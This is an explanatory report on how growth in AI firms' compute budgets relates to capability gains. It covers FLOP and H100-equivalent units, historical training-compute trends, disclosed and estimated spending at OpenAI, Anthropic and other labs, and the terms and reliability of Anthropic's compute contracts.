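# What growth in AI firms' compute budgets implies about the pace of capability gains

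## Compute budgets and why forecasters watch them

Compute is the computing power that firms use to develop and run AI models. A firm's compute budget is the amount it spends, or plans to spend, on that power in a year. Forecasters treat growth in these budgets as a proxy for how fast AI systems will improve. In the simplest case, they reason that if a firm tripled its compute last year and plans to triple it again, its models should keep improving at about the same pace. They apply the same reasoning to slowdowns. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) derived from a simple model that halving the growth rate of compute would also halve the growth rate of the length of tasks that AI systems can complete.

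Forecasters watch compute partly because it is easier to measure than other drivers of AI progress. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) named three drivers (better algorithms, data and compute) and called compute "unusually quantifiable". There is no agreed unit for a good idea, and a dataset's value depends on what a model can learn from it, but figures for chips, megawatts and dollars appear in contracts, accounts and press leaks. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on the AI industry, went further in a report with data to May 2024, describing compute as the best available predictor of broad AI capabilities.

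Forecasters also learn about budgets early, because firms have to reserve data centers well before using them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that building and reserving a data center takes "a year or two". Anthropic's share prospectus refers to capacity purchased 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the largest sites take about two years to build. A forecaster can therefore estimate how much compute a firm will have in 2028 before the firm has decided what to train on it.

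These contracts are not fully binding, however. Tom's Hardware reported that either Anthropic or its supplier can end at least one large deal on 90 days' notice after an initial period. The contracts also fix only a firm's total compute. Amodei said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that a firm chooses this total first, and customer demand then determines how much is left for research.

### Units and kinds of compute

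Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is essentially a single addition or multiplication. The size of a training run is its total number of FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, the language model it released in March 2023. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. Nvidia's H100, the chip behind much of the build-up of 2023, is rated at 1,979 trillion FLOP per second in 8-bit arithmetic. At that speed, a single H100 would take about 320 years to complete a run of GPT-4's size. In practice it would take longer, because chips do not reach their rated speed during training.

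Outsiders can estimate the compute used in a training run from the model or from the hardware. For AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, OpenAI multiplied the operations needed per image by the number of images and the number of passes through them, and got about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Its hardware estimate, based on two graphics chips running for five to six days at an assumed third of their rated speed, was about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Such close agreement is lucky, since OpenAI aimed only to be correct within a factor of two or three.

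The usual unit for whole fleets of chips is the H100-equivalent (H100e). Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) defines it by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of the H100 and multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. Because the measure is based on specifications, an idle fleet counts the same as a busy one.

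Firms often state their capacity in gigawatts of electrical power, each enough for roughly a million US homes. Some figures cover only the power that the computing equipment draws (IT power), and others cover the whole facility, including cooling. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) models facility power as 1.1 to 1.7 times IT power. The computing capacity per gigawatt also changes with each generation of chips. Epoch assigns an Nvidia H100 about 1,450 watts of IT power and the newer GB200, which is 2.53 times as fast, about 2,090 watts. A gigawatt of IT power can therefore run about 690,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) using H100s, or about 1.2 million using GB200s. A firm that replaced its H100s with GB200s could increase its computing capacity by three quarters and report no growth in gigawatts.

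Spending on compute grows at a different rate from performance or power. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the performance of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months, their hardware cost every year and their power requirements every 13 months. Those rates equal yearly growth of 2.5-fold, 2-fold and 1.9-fold. A claim that a firm's "compute tripled" is therefore unclear unless it specifies which measure tripled.

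What the compute is used for matters just as much. Training compute is the FLOP used in the runs that produce a released model. Experimental compute is used in research runs that do not produce a released model, including what Epoch AI describes as "derisking runs", which prepare for the final run. R&D compute is the sum of the two. Inference compute runs the finished model, for instance when a customer asks it a question. The same chips can often do all of this work, and Anthropic describes its compute as a single resource shared across all workloads, so a firm's chip count does not show how many chips are being used to develop the next model.

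### The arithmetic of growth

Authors in this field express growth as a yearly factor, as a doubling time or in orders of magnitude (OOM, factors of ten) per year. All of these describe the same exponential curve. If a quantity grows by a factor g each year, then

doubling time in months = 12 × log 2 / log g

OOM per year = log₁₀ g

With threefold annual growth (g = 3), the doubling time is 12 × 0.693 / 1.099, or about 7.6 months, and the growth is 0.48 orders of magnitude (OOM) per year.

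| Yearly factor | Doubling time | OOM per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 12 months | 0.30 |
| 2.5× | 9.1 months | 0.40 |
| 3× | 7.6 months | 0.48 |
| 4× | 6 months | 0.60 |
| 5× | 5.2 months | 0.70 |
| 10× | 3.6 months | 1.00 |

When forecasters say that growth halves, they mean that the logarithm of the annual growth factor g halves. Growth of 3× a year therefore halves to √3, or about 1.7× a year, with a doubling time of 15 months, rather than to 1.5×. The logarithm is convenient because when quantities are multiplied, their logarithmic growth rates add.

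Yearly purchases should also be distinguished from installed capacity. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide is growing 2.5× a year, but this figure describes growth in the capacity added each quarter. Installed capacity keeps growing even if additions stay flat, though by a smaller factor each year. A firm's spending can also rise in a year when most of the capacity it has ordered is still under construction.

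### From money to ability

An AI firm's budget leads to a more useful AI system through several steps. The firm buys or rents chips and assigns some of them to R&D, which yields larger training runs and better methods. Both improve the model performance that researchers measure during training or on standard tests. That performance then has to translate into something people care about, such as the ability to finish a week's programming work unaided. The simple inference from budget growth to capability growth holds if every step preserves the growth rate or changes it by a constant proportion, but any step can change it in a less regular way.

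As far as the training run, the links are a matter of bookkeeping:

growth in training compute = growth in spending × growth in FLOP per dollar × change in the R&D share × change in the share of R&D that goes into final training runs

AI chips have been delivering more performance per dollar, so compute grows faster than spending. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of the most compute-intensive training runs had risen 2.4× a year since 2016, much more slowly than the compute they used. Epoch AI now estimates higher cost growth, at 3.5× a year, compared with 5× for training compute. It also estimates that the performance a dollar of AI chips buys has risen 49 percent a year since 2023. Price-performance was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, so a forecast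 that applies the average to a single year can be well off.

To see how much these shares matter, suppose a hypothetical firm's spending triples in a year and FLOP per dollar rises by 49 percent, so its total compute grows about 4.5×. If customer demand pushes the R&D share down from 60 to 45 percent, and final training runs fall from 20 to 15 percent of R&D, training compute grows only 2.5×. If the shares instead rise from 45 to 60 percent and from 15 to 20 percent, it grows nearly 8×. With the same budget, training compute doubles every nine months in the first case and every four months in the second. Such shifts cannot go on for long, because no share can exceed 100 percent, and over a decade they matter less than spending and chip prices. But most forecasts from compute budgets look only two to four years ahead, and over that span a change in shares can outweigh a change in the budget.

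Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to empirical results, that relate a model's performance to the compute, data or parameters used. They generally show diminishing returns, with each further gain taking a multiple of the previous compute, so forecasters focus more on growth factors than on absolute amounts. Better methods complicate these forecasts because they let a firm reach the same performance with less compute, and firms find them partly by running experiments that also use compute.

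People who expect AI capability to depend on compute disagree about how closely the two are linked. Whitfill and colleagues treat experimental compute as the only input that limits the search for better methods, so in their model a compute slowdown reduces progress through both smaller training runs and slower research. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), in which the evaluation organisation METR introduced its measure of task length, predicts a milder effect, with limits on compute slowing the trend somewhat and more investment in algorithms partly offsetting the loss. The main point of disagreement is whether researchers, human or artificial, can substitute for experiments when compute is short.

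### "AI and Compute" and its trend

The habit of reading progress off compute growth goes back largely to OpenAI's post of May 2018, which Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, wrote with Danny Hernandez. They estimated the training compute of well-known AI results from AlexNet in 2012 to AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing program that the laboratory DeepMind presented in 2017. Over that period the compute in the largest runs had grown more than 300,000-fold, with a doubling time of 3.4 months. Growth at the pace of Moore's law, the rule of thumb that has chips doubling in capacity about every two years, would have produced a factor of seven, as OpenAI pointed out. (Older accounts such as AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) give 3.5 months, the figure in the post's original wording.)

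Amodei and Hernandez focused on the compute used to train a single model rather than the capacity of the biggest data center, because they considered it the number most likely to correlate with how powerful the best models are. They warned that compute per model "differs greatly from total bulk compute". A firm's compute budget is a bulk figure, so a forecaster who starts from it has to estimate the compute used per model.

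The hardware for the largest runs still cost only single-digit millions of dollars, so OpenAI thought the trend could continue for several more years and that it would be a mistake to be confident it would stop soon. It also noted that cost would eventually limit the trend. Two months later, *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) called the rate "astoundingly fast" and asked what would follow if experiments kept growing like that.

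Training compute for the largest AI models did not keep doubling every 3.4 months, a rate of more than 11× a year. Among the ten largest models at any time, Epoch AI found strong evidence that growth slowed around 2018, to about 4.2× a year (90 percent confidence interval 3.6 to 4.9). GPT-3, which OpenAI released in May 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train. If compute had doubled every 3.4 months from there, the largest model of March 2023 would have taken roughly 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 15 times Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. Growth of 4× a year gives a figure below that estimate, and growth of 5× a year gives one above it.

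Some of the difference comes from the choice of end point. The 2018 analysis stopped just after the release of AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two DeepMind programs that used far more training compute than other models of their time, mostly to generate data by simulating games. When Epoch AI included both programs, it found faster growth before their release and slower growth afterwards, at 3.3× a year. Epoch's tentative explanation for the slowdown is that until about 2018, experiments were small compared with the hardware that already existed, so developers could scale up by using more of it. Runs beyond about 10²² FLOP required spending on large dedicated clusters.

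The slower trend has held. Epoch AI estimates, in figures updated in November 2026, that training compute for leading language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. It attributes most of the growth in training compute since 2010 to higher spending and the rest to better hardware.

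## What AI firms spend on compute and plan to spend

Two disclosures in 2026 made the budgets behind this growth easier to see. In January, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, published the power capacity of the firm's computing fleet for three successive years. In late October, Anthropic published the prospectus for its share offering, which gives its compute spending for each half-year. It amended the prospectus twice in November. Google and Meta publish no such figures for their AI labs, so outsiders estimate them from chip sales, data center sites and executives' remarks.

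Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, put OpenAI's compute capacity at 0.2 GW in 2023, 0.6 GW in 2024 and about 1.9 GW in 2025, roughly tripling each year. Anthropic reported that its compute and infrastructure expenses rose from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, according to NDTV Profit. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts them at $433 million for 2023 and nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) compares five developers by estimating how much chip capacity each had at the end of 2025 for research, training and serving users combined.

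The table shows power and chip capacity at the end of each period, and spending for the whole period. The ranges in brackets are 90 percent intervals.

| Firm | Period | Power | Chip capacity (H100e) | Spending on compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 | – |
| | 2024 | 0.6 GW | 384,000 (276,000–485,000) | $6.8 billion |
| | 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1,743,000 (1,251,000–2,185,000) | $16.3 billion |
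| Anthropic | 2023 | – | – | $433 million |
| | 2024 | – | 209,000 (145,000–298,000) | $2.5 billion |
| | First half of 2025 | – | – | $2.33 billion |
| | 2025 | 1.4 GW | 1,190,000 (842,000–1,717,000) | $6.8–7.3 billion |
| | First half of 2026 | – | – | $8.945 billion |
| | Third quarter of 2026 | – | – | nearly $10 billion |
| Google DeepMind | 2024 | – | 420,000 (214,000–775,000) | – |
| | 2025 | – | 1,583,000 (1,008,000–2,549,000) | – |
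| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 2024 | – | 248,000 (124,000–480,000) | – |
| | 2025 | – | 996,000 (606,000–1,638,000) | – |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 2024 | – | 203,000 (171,000–237,000) | – |
| | 2025 | – | 615,000 (551,000–700,000) | – |

The entries vary in reliability. Anthropic's 2024 spending and the lower figure for 2025 come from the technology news site The Information, and Epoch AI notes that the 2025 figure is based on company projections from December 2025. A leaked draft of the prospectus put the full-year figure at $7.3 billion, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Updated S-1* (2026). The number is plausible, but the source is weak because it is a reposted market commentary. The 1.4 GW figure is OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's capacity, from a memo to OpenAI's investors. OpenAI's spending figures come from press reports and are consistent with what is known of its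 2025 accounts. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs that year went to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier, though some of that money may not have bought compute.

OpenAI and Anthropic also differ in which compute they count as their own. Cloud companies sell access to both firms' models on their own platforms. Anthropic pays for the chips that run its models there, but OpenAI did not, at least until 2026. Epoch AI follows each firm's own accounting and estimates that treating this compute differently could change the totals by 10 to 25 percent.

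Epoch AI summarises the spending records as growth of 4× a year at Anthropic and 3× a year at OpenAI. Anthropic's growth has been uneven. Its spending grew 5.8× in 2024, between 2.7× and 2.9× in 2025, and 3.8× from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026. It then rose from $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to about $9.9 billion in the third. The second-quarter figure comes from Fortune, as relayed by UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*, and the third-quarter figure comes from subtracting first-half spending from the nine-month total of $18.8 billion in Observer. Growth of 1.8× in three months would be almost tenfold if sustained for a year, but a single quarter is too little evidence for that projection.

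For Google DeepMind, Epoch starts from the chips Google owned at the end of 2025, about 5 million H100e, assumes that 69 percent of them were operating, and assigns 46 percent of those to DeepMind. The DeepMind share draws on a statement by Google's finance chief that about half of the company's machine-learning compute served the cloud business, but Epoch says it still involves "significant guesswork". Epoch estimates the compute of Meta's lab the same way, with an assumed share of about half. The resulting growth factors for 2025, 3.8× for DeepMind and 4× for Meta's lab, therefore mostly reflect how fast the parent companies' fleets grew, and would not reflect a decision to move chips from advertising to AI research.

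SpaceXAI's compute is easier to measure because most of its chips sit in two data centers near Memphis, Colossus 1 and 2, and its parent company, SpaceX, has published details about them. (Epoch's methodology page gives a slightly higher estimate than the table, 635,000 H100e.) SpaceX's installed capacity rose from 0.4 GW in June 2025 to 1.4 GW in June 2026, according to Heffernan in *SpaceX*, but in 2026 Anthropic took over all of Colossus 1 as a tenant. Crediting the whole 3.5-fold growth to SpaceXAI's own models would therefore count the same chips for two firms.

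### From gigawatts to chips

OpenAI's power capacity grew 9.5× from the end of 2023 to the end of 2025, while its computing capacity in H100e grew about 17×. Computing capacity grew faster because the chips became more efficient. Each gigawatt supported about 515,000 H100e in 2023 and about 917,000 in 2025, or 1.8 times as many. The 2023 figure is below the 690,000 that a fleet made up only of H100s would reach, so OpenAI's fleet that year must have included many older chips. The 2025 figure lies between the H100's 690,000 and the newer GB200's 1.2 million.

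Epoch does not know which chips OpenAI used, so it assumes that the capacity OpenAI added each year had the same chip mix as Nvidia's sales half a quarter to two quarters earlier, to allow for delivery and installation. In 2025 OpenAI added 1.3 GW and, on this estimate, about 1.36 million H100e, or just over a million per gigawatt. That ratio would result if roughly two thirds of the new power went to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200.

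OpenAI rounded its figures to the nearest 0.1 GW, which makes the early ones imprecise. The 0.2 GW figure could be anything from 0.15 to 0.25 GW, so growth over the two years could have been anywhere from 7.6× to 12.7×. Epoch also gives a 10 percent chance that OpenAI's numbers measure facility power rather than IT power.

Anthropic's power has to be converted to H100e at a different rate, because the company rents chips designed by Amazon and Google as well as Nvidia's. Epoch assumes that Amazon's Trainium2 chip accounted for about half of Anthropic's power at the end of 2025, based on the size of Project Rainier, an Amazon campus in Indiana built for Anthropic. Trainium2 delivers about 754,000 H100e per gigawatt and the rest of the fleet about 977,000. The blended rate is about 865,000, which converts the 1.4 GW in OpenAI's memo to 1.19 million H100e. Raising the Trainium2 share from 20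 to 80 percent lowers the result by only 15 percent. OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's power is a larger source of uncertainty.

### From dollars to operations

To convert a rental bill into chips, one divides the yearly rate of spending by what it costs to rent one H100e for a year:

H100e = spending per year / (price per H100e-hour × 8,760 hours)

Epoch used this formula to estimate Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2024. It estimated that Anthropic was then spending $3.58 billion a year on compute and that renting one H100e cost $1.95 an hour, or about $17,100 a year. Dividing the annual spending by the annual rental price gives 209,000 H100e.

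Anthropic spent only $2.5 billion during 2024, however. A yearly total describes the average over the year, while capacity refers to its last day, and for a fast-growing firm the two are far apart. If spending grows smoothly by a factor g each year, then

spending rate at year end = the year's spending × ln g / (1 − 1/g)

If spending grows threefold in a year, the annualized rate at the end of the year is 1.65 times the year's total, and if it grows fourfold, 1.85 times. For Anthropic, 2.7-fold growth between 2024 and 2025 would give a rate of $4 billion a year at the end of 2024. Epoch chose a lower figure because it thought more of the growth came late in 2025.

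The prospectus supports that guess. Anthropic spent $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025, which leaves $4.5 billion to $5 billion for the second half. It spent about $3.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026. These figures also help explain a discrepancy that Epoch had noted: OpenAI's memo gave Anthropic about three quarters of OpenAI's power capacity, but Anthropic's compute bill for 2025 was only 42 percent of OpenAI's. At the turn of the year, Anthropic was probably spending at an annual rate of about $12 billion. At $1.34 per H100e-hour, Epoch's central price for long contracts in late 2025, that pays for about a million H100e, which is well inside the interval Epoch derived from power.

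Epoch estimated OpenAI's computing capacity from both spending and power. The estimates nearly agree for the end of 2025, at 1.64 million H100e from spending and 1.74 million from power, but for the end of 2024 they are 506,000 and 384,000. OpenAI's capacity therefore grew 3.2× in 2025 by the spending method and 4.5× by the power method. Epoch prefers the power figures because OpenAI disclosed them directly, but any forecast based on the firm's recent growth depends heavily on which method is used. OpenAI's spending itself grew only 2.4× from 2024 to 2025.

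An H100e running for a year at its rated speed performs about 6.2 × 10²² FLOP, so OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could in theory perform about 1.1 × 10²⁹ FLOP a year. Assuming it achieved a third of that, the total would equal about 1,800 training runs of GPT-4's size. OpenAI did far fewer such runs, since much of the fleet was serving users or running experiments.

#### Prices, ownership and scarcity

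The price of a one-year H100 rental fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to a little over $2 during 2024. By August 2025, customers who signed for three years paid about $1.30 an hour for an H100 and $3.30 for a GB200, according to surveys by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Epoch used. The GB200 is about 2.5 times as fast, so the price per H100-equivalent was almost the same. Operations per dollar rose by nearly half between the end of 2024, when Epoch assumed a price of $1.95 for Anthropic, and late 2025, when the price was $1.34. Some of that gain may reflect longer contracts rather than better chips.

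Firms that own their chips account for compute differently from firms that rent them. Epoch puts the 2024 investment in xAI's Colossus data center at $6 billion. Spread over six years, that is $1 billion a year, and because the site opened in September, xAI may have recorded only about $300 million of it as an expense in 2024. Comparing the $6 billion with a renter's yearly bill would greatly overstate the compute xAI had available. Owners also avoid paying the cloud company's profit margin. Epoch estimates that Google's own chips cost it less than $1 per H100e-hour, so a dollar in DeepMind's budget buys more compute than one in OpenAI's.

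Estimates of the cost per gigawatt vary. Epoch puts a typical one-gigawatt data center at $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate, or $42.5 billion over five years. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, mentioned $70 billion for building and operating a gigawatt for five years, as the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *Сэм Альтман рассказал, как OpenAI собирается автоматизировать строительство дата-центров* (2026). Suppliers' margins, financing and expensive memory could each explain part of the gap. Altman's figure is equivalent to $14 billion per gigawatt a year, which is close to what OpenAI spent in 2025. If its capacity grew at a constant percentage rate from 0.6 to 1.9 GW during 2025, it averaged about 1.13 GW, and the $16.3 billion it spent that year comes to $14.4 billion per gigawatt.

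Prices turned upwards in 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reported in May that GPU-hour prices had risen about 30 percent since the start of the year, and named OpenAI and Anthropic as the most likely cause. Some later deals look far more expensive. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 for 110,000 chips, which Epoch presumes to be Blackwells equal to about 280,000 H100e. That works out to about $4.50 per H100e-hour, roughly three times the contract price of a year earlier.

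Anthropic bought compute in the same market. In May it agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, which would be more than a third of its third-quarter spending if it paid the full rate throughout. When demand exceeded its contracted capacity, it also bought $5 billion of short-term compute, which by its own account cost much more than long contracts, Infobae reported. Anthropic's compute therefore probably grew more slowly than its spending during 2026. In 2025 its compute grew faster than its spending, so using one year's ratio of compute to spending for the other would give the wrong estimate of compute growth.

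### OpenAI's plans

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the firm would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times the 2025 figure. At $14 billion per gigawatt, this would pay for an average of 3.6 GW over the year. Starting from 1.9 GW, OpenAI would have to end the year at about 6 GW to reach that average, which matches the 5 to 6 GW that Epoch cites from outside forecasts. If all of its capacity cost 30 percent more, OpenAI would reach only about 3.8 GW, doubling its capacity rather than tripling it. The first estimate should be closer, because OpenAI reportedly rents mostly on long contracts and would pay the higher prices only for the capacity it adds.

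OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is "low double-digit" gigawatts. Epoch interprets this as perhaps 12 GW at the end of the year, which would mean growth of 2.5× a year from the end of 2025. The rate would be 2.3× with 10 GW and 2.8× with 15 GW, so all three are below the threefold growth of 2024 and 2025. If OpenAI reaches 6 GW at the end of 2026, it would only need to double its capacity in 2027 to reach 12 GW. Capacity in H100e should grow faster than capacity in gigawatts, since newer chips added about a third a year to OpenAI's compute per gigawatt in 2024 and 2025.

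In February 2026, OpenAI told investors that it was aiming to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030. A July presentation put spending on computing power and infrastructure at about $856 billion by the end of 2030, according to CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* (2026). Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, points out that the July figure may cover more than the February one, so part of the 43 percent increase could come from a difference in what was counted.

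These accounts don't break down either total by year. If OpenAI spends $50 billion in 2026 and its spending then grows at a steady rate, a total of $600 billion for 2026 to 2030 implies growth of about 1.45× a year, and a total of $856 billion implies about 1.65×. At the higher rate, OpenAI would spend about $366 billion in 2030, somewhat more than the $350 billion of revenue it projects for that year, so faster growth at first and slower growth later seems likelier than steady growth. Spending could not keep tripling for long even under the larger total. Spending $50 billion in 2026, $150 billion in 2027 and $450 billion in 2028 would use up $650 billion of the $856 billion, leaving about $200 billion for the next two years.

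If performance per dollar keeps rising by 49 percent a year, spending growth of 1.65× produces compute growth of about 2.5×. With the longer-run gain of about 30 percent that Epoch used in May, compute growth would be 2.1×. Both are well below the fourfold yearly growth in H100e that OpenAI achieved up to 2025. OpenAI's financial plan therefore points to a slowdown in compute growth before the end of the decade, unless the company raises its projections again as it did in July.

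Plans for Google's and Meta's labs are harder to isolate. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the largest cloud and internet companies will together invest $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. These sums pay for much of the capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic rent, so adding them to the two firms' budgets would count the same chips twice. SpaceX also rents out compute. Epoch expects its Colossus 2 to reach about 1.8 million H100 equivalents by early 2027, but SpaceXAI will have only the capacity that SpaceX does not rent to others.

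### Anthropic's contracts

Anthropic has published its signed commitments rather than a spending target. In November 2025 it announced plans to invest $50 billion in American compute infrastructure, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*. Its amended prospectus of 10 November 2026 disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Agreements with no fixed dollar amount add another $150 billion to $175 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*.

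The published totals for Anthropic's compute spending are not comparable enough to plot as a growth curve. In September, Reuters reported from a confidential draft of the company's IPO filing that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion with six partners over a decade (CNA, *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*). The first public version left the total blank, so in October MarketWatch added up the deals in it and got up to $807 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) explains that the two figures are not interchangeable because MarketWatch combined firm commitments with potential spending, on different terms. UA.News gives a total of $417 billion as of the end of 2025. That is hard to reconcile with the $55 billion of minimum purchases that Tom's Hardware reports for the same date, even though the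 $55 billion excludes equipment leases.

Under the yearly schedule, $70.7 billion of the $900.9 billion falls due in the year to September 2027. That is 3.3 times what Anthropic spent on compute in the year to September 2026, which was roughly $21 billion to $22 billion if the last quarter of 2025 cost between $2.5 billion and $3 billion. But it is only 1.8 times the annualized spending of the third quarter of 2026, which was already close to $40 billion. If spending rose smoothly from that third-quarter rate, it would have to grow about 2.4× a year to total $70.7 billion over the following year. At 4× a year, the trend since 2023, the total would be about $100 billion.

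These comparisons are between expenses and commitments, which differ in timing and coverage. Anthropic records an expense when compute becomes available to it, whereas a commitment falls due on the date in the contract. Expenses also include short-term purchases that don't appear in any long-term schedule, and commitments include payments that Anthropic may never have to make (about $213.8 billion of the total in early November was subject to termination rights or unmet conditions). The expenses Anthropic reports could therefore be higher or lower than the $70.7 billion. They could be much higher if the firm keeps buying extra capacity as it did in 2026.

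Later years in the schedule are more misleading. In the version of 2 November, the total was $895.4 billion, with about $447.5 billion due by the end of 2030, including $69.8 billion in the first year. That leaves $377.7 billion for the 39 months from October 2027 to December 2030, or about $116 billion a year, which is 1.7 times the first year's payments. The midpoints of the two periods are about two years apart, so payments would grow about 1.26× a year. Read as a plan, the schedule would have Anthropic's spending growth fall from 4× a year to that rate starting in late 2027.

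But a contract schedule contains only what a firm has already signed, and firms sign for the near future first. The same document leaves about $448 billion for the 15 years from 2031 to 2045, or $30 billion a year, less than half of what is due in the first year. That drop reflects contracts Anthropic has yet to sign, not a plan to shrink its fleet after 2030. Its minimum purchase commitments rose from $55 billion to $265.6 billion in the first half of 2026, and by October it had added about $245 billion more, including leases, according to Tom's Hardware. The schedule can also miss near-term spending. The agreement with SpaceX did not exist at the end of 2025, but by the summer of 2026 it was among Anthropic's largest costs.

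## Whether the planned growth can be delivered

Few compute plans are old enough to check against results. The ones we can check suggest that forecasters can predict the world's supply of AI chips better than any one firm's share of it.

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) is an early forecast that supplements AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. It predicted that the world's stock of AI chips would grow 2.25× a year, reaching 18 million H100e at the end of 2025 and 100 million by the end of 2027. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, so the forecast for that date was only about 10 percent too low. The forecast was less accurate about the growth rate. Epoch found that the stock tripled in 2025, whereas Dean's figures imply growth of 2.1× from a higher starting point.

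Dean expected the leading AI company's compute to grow 3.4× a year, faster than the world total, because the company would use a growing share of the chips. Dean estimated that OpenAI had 460,000 H100e at the end of 2024. Growth at that rate gives 1.56 million a year later, close to Epoch's estimate of 1.74 million. The forecast for xAI was much less accurate. The firm had announced about $30 billion of spending on AI servers for 2025, which Dean converted into 1.3 million additional H100e. On Epoch's figures, xAI added only about 400,000.

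The AI firms' own projections have more often been too low. In December 2025 Anthropic expected to spend $6.8 billion on compute that year, but it spent $7.3 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. OpenAI raised its spending projection to 2030 by 43 percent between February and July 2026, though the later figure may cover more. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that it has underestimated its compute needs in the past (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). But demand was growing unusually fast throughout this period, so these cases are a poor guide to how firms would change their plans in a downturn.

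A planned data center can also pass from one firm to another. In March 2026, Microsoft signed a letter of intent for a data center that the London company Nscale was planning in West Virginia, but it withdrew that summer. Anthropic then agreed to pay $45 billion over six years for about 460 megawatts there, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Ramps Up Infrastructure Spending Ahead Of IPO, Says Report*. A forecaster who had counted the site as Microsoft's would have been wrong about that firm's capacity but not about the world's supply.

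### What Anthropic has to pay for

Anthropic's commitments stood at $895.4 billion in early November 2026. They include some contracts it can't get out of and others that may never take effect. The table shows the largest contracts, with terms from Infobae, CNA and Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Amended* (2026).

| Supplier | Amount | Period | Ways out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Serious breach by Google |
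| Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | From November 2026 | Serious breach by Microsoft |
| Broadcom (equipment leases) | About $161 billion | Five-year leases | Default by either side |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | 90 days' notice by either side, from early 2027 |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | Until 2033 | Nscale fails to find financing |
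| Lambda | Up to $41.3 billion | Until 2034 | Lambda fails to secure its site lease ($34.9 billion of the total) |

Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom a total of about $437 billion whether or not it uses the capacity. Under the Amazon contract, for example, Anthropic pays the difference if its purchases fall short of $110 billion by April 2036, according to Mint's *Explained*. The minimum covers the whole period, so it gives little indication of how much compute Anthropic will buy from Amazon in any one year.

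The SpaceX contracts are the least secure of the large ones, and they matter most in the near term. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* puts their price at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. The price agreed in May was $1.25 billion a month. The new price is nearly as much as the $3.3 billion a month Anthropic spent on all its compute in the third quarter.

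Either Anthropic or SpaceX can give notice from January 2027 on one agreement and from March 2027 on another, so Anthropic could lose the first block of capacity by early April and the second by the end of May. Cape Fear Advisors expect Anthropic to drop SpaceX before any other supplier, because Anthropic pays SpaceX more per month than it pays on average under any other contract it names. Anthropic also plans to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as that arrives. SpaceX could end the deals too, for instance if it wanted the chips for its own models. A forecast that counts this capacity through 2029 assumes that neither company ends the agreements.

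The $213.8 billion in commitments includes only those that a party can already end or that await conditions such as a supplier's financing. Only $4.3 billion of this falls due in the year to September 2027, about 6 percent of that year's payments. About a quarter of the payments due later are conditional or terminable. At the full rate, payments to SpaceX would exceed $4.3 billion within two months, so that figure can't include most of the coming year's payments to SpaceX. The near-term schedule is therefore less secure than the 6 percent suggests.

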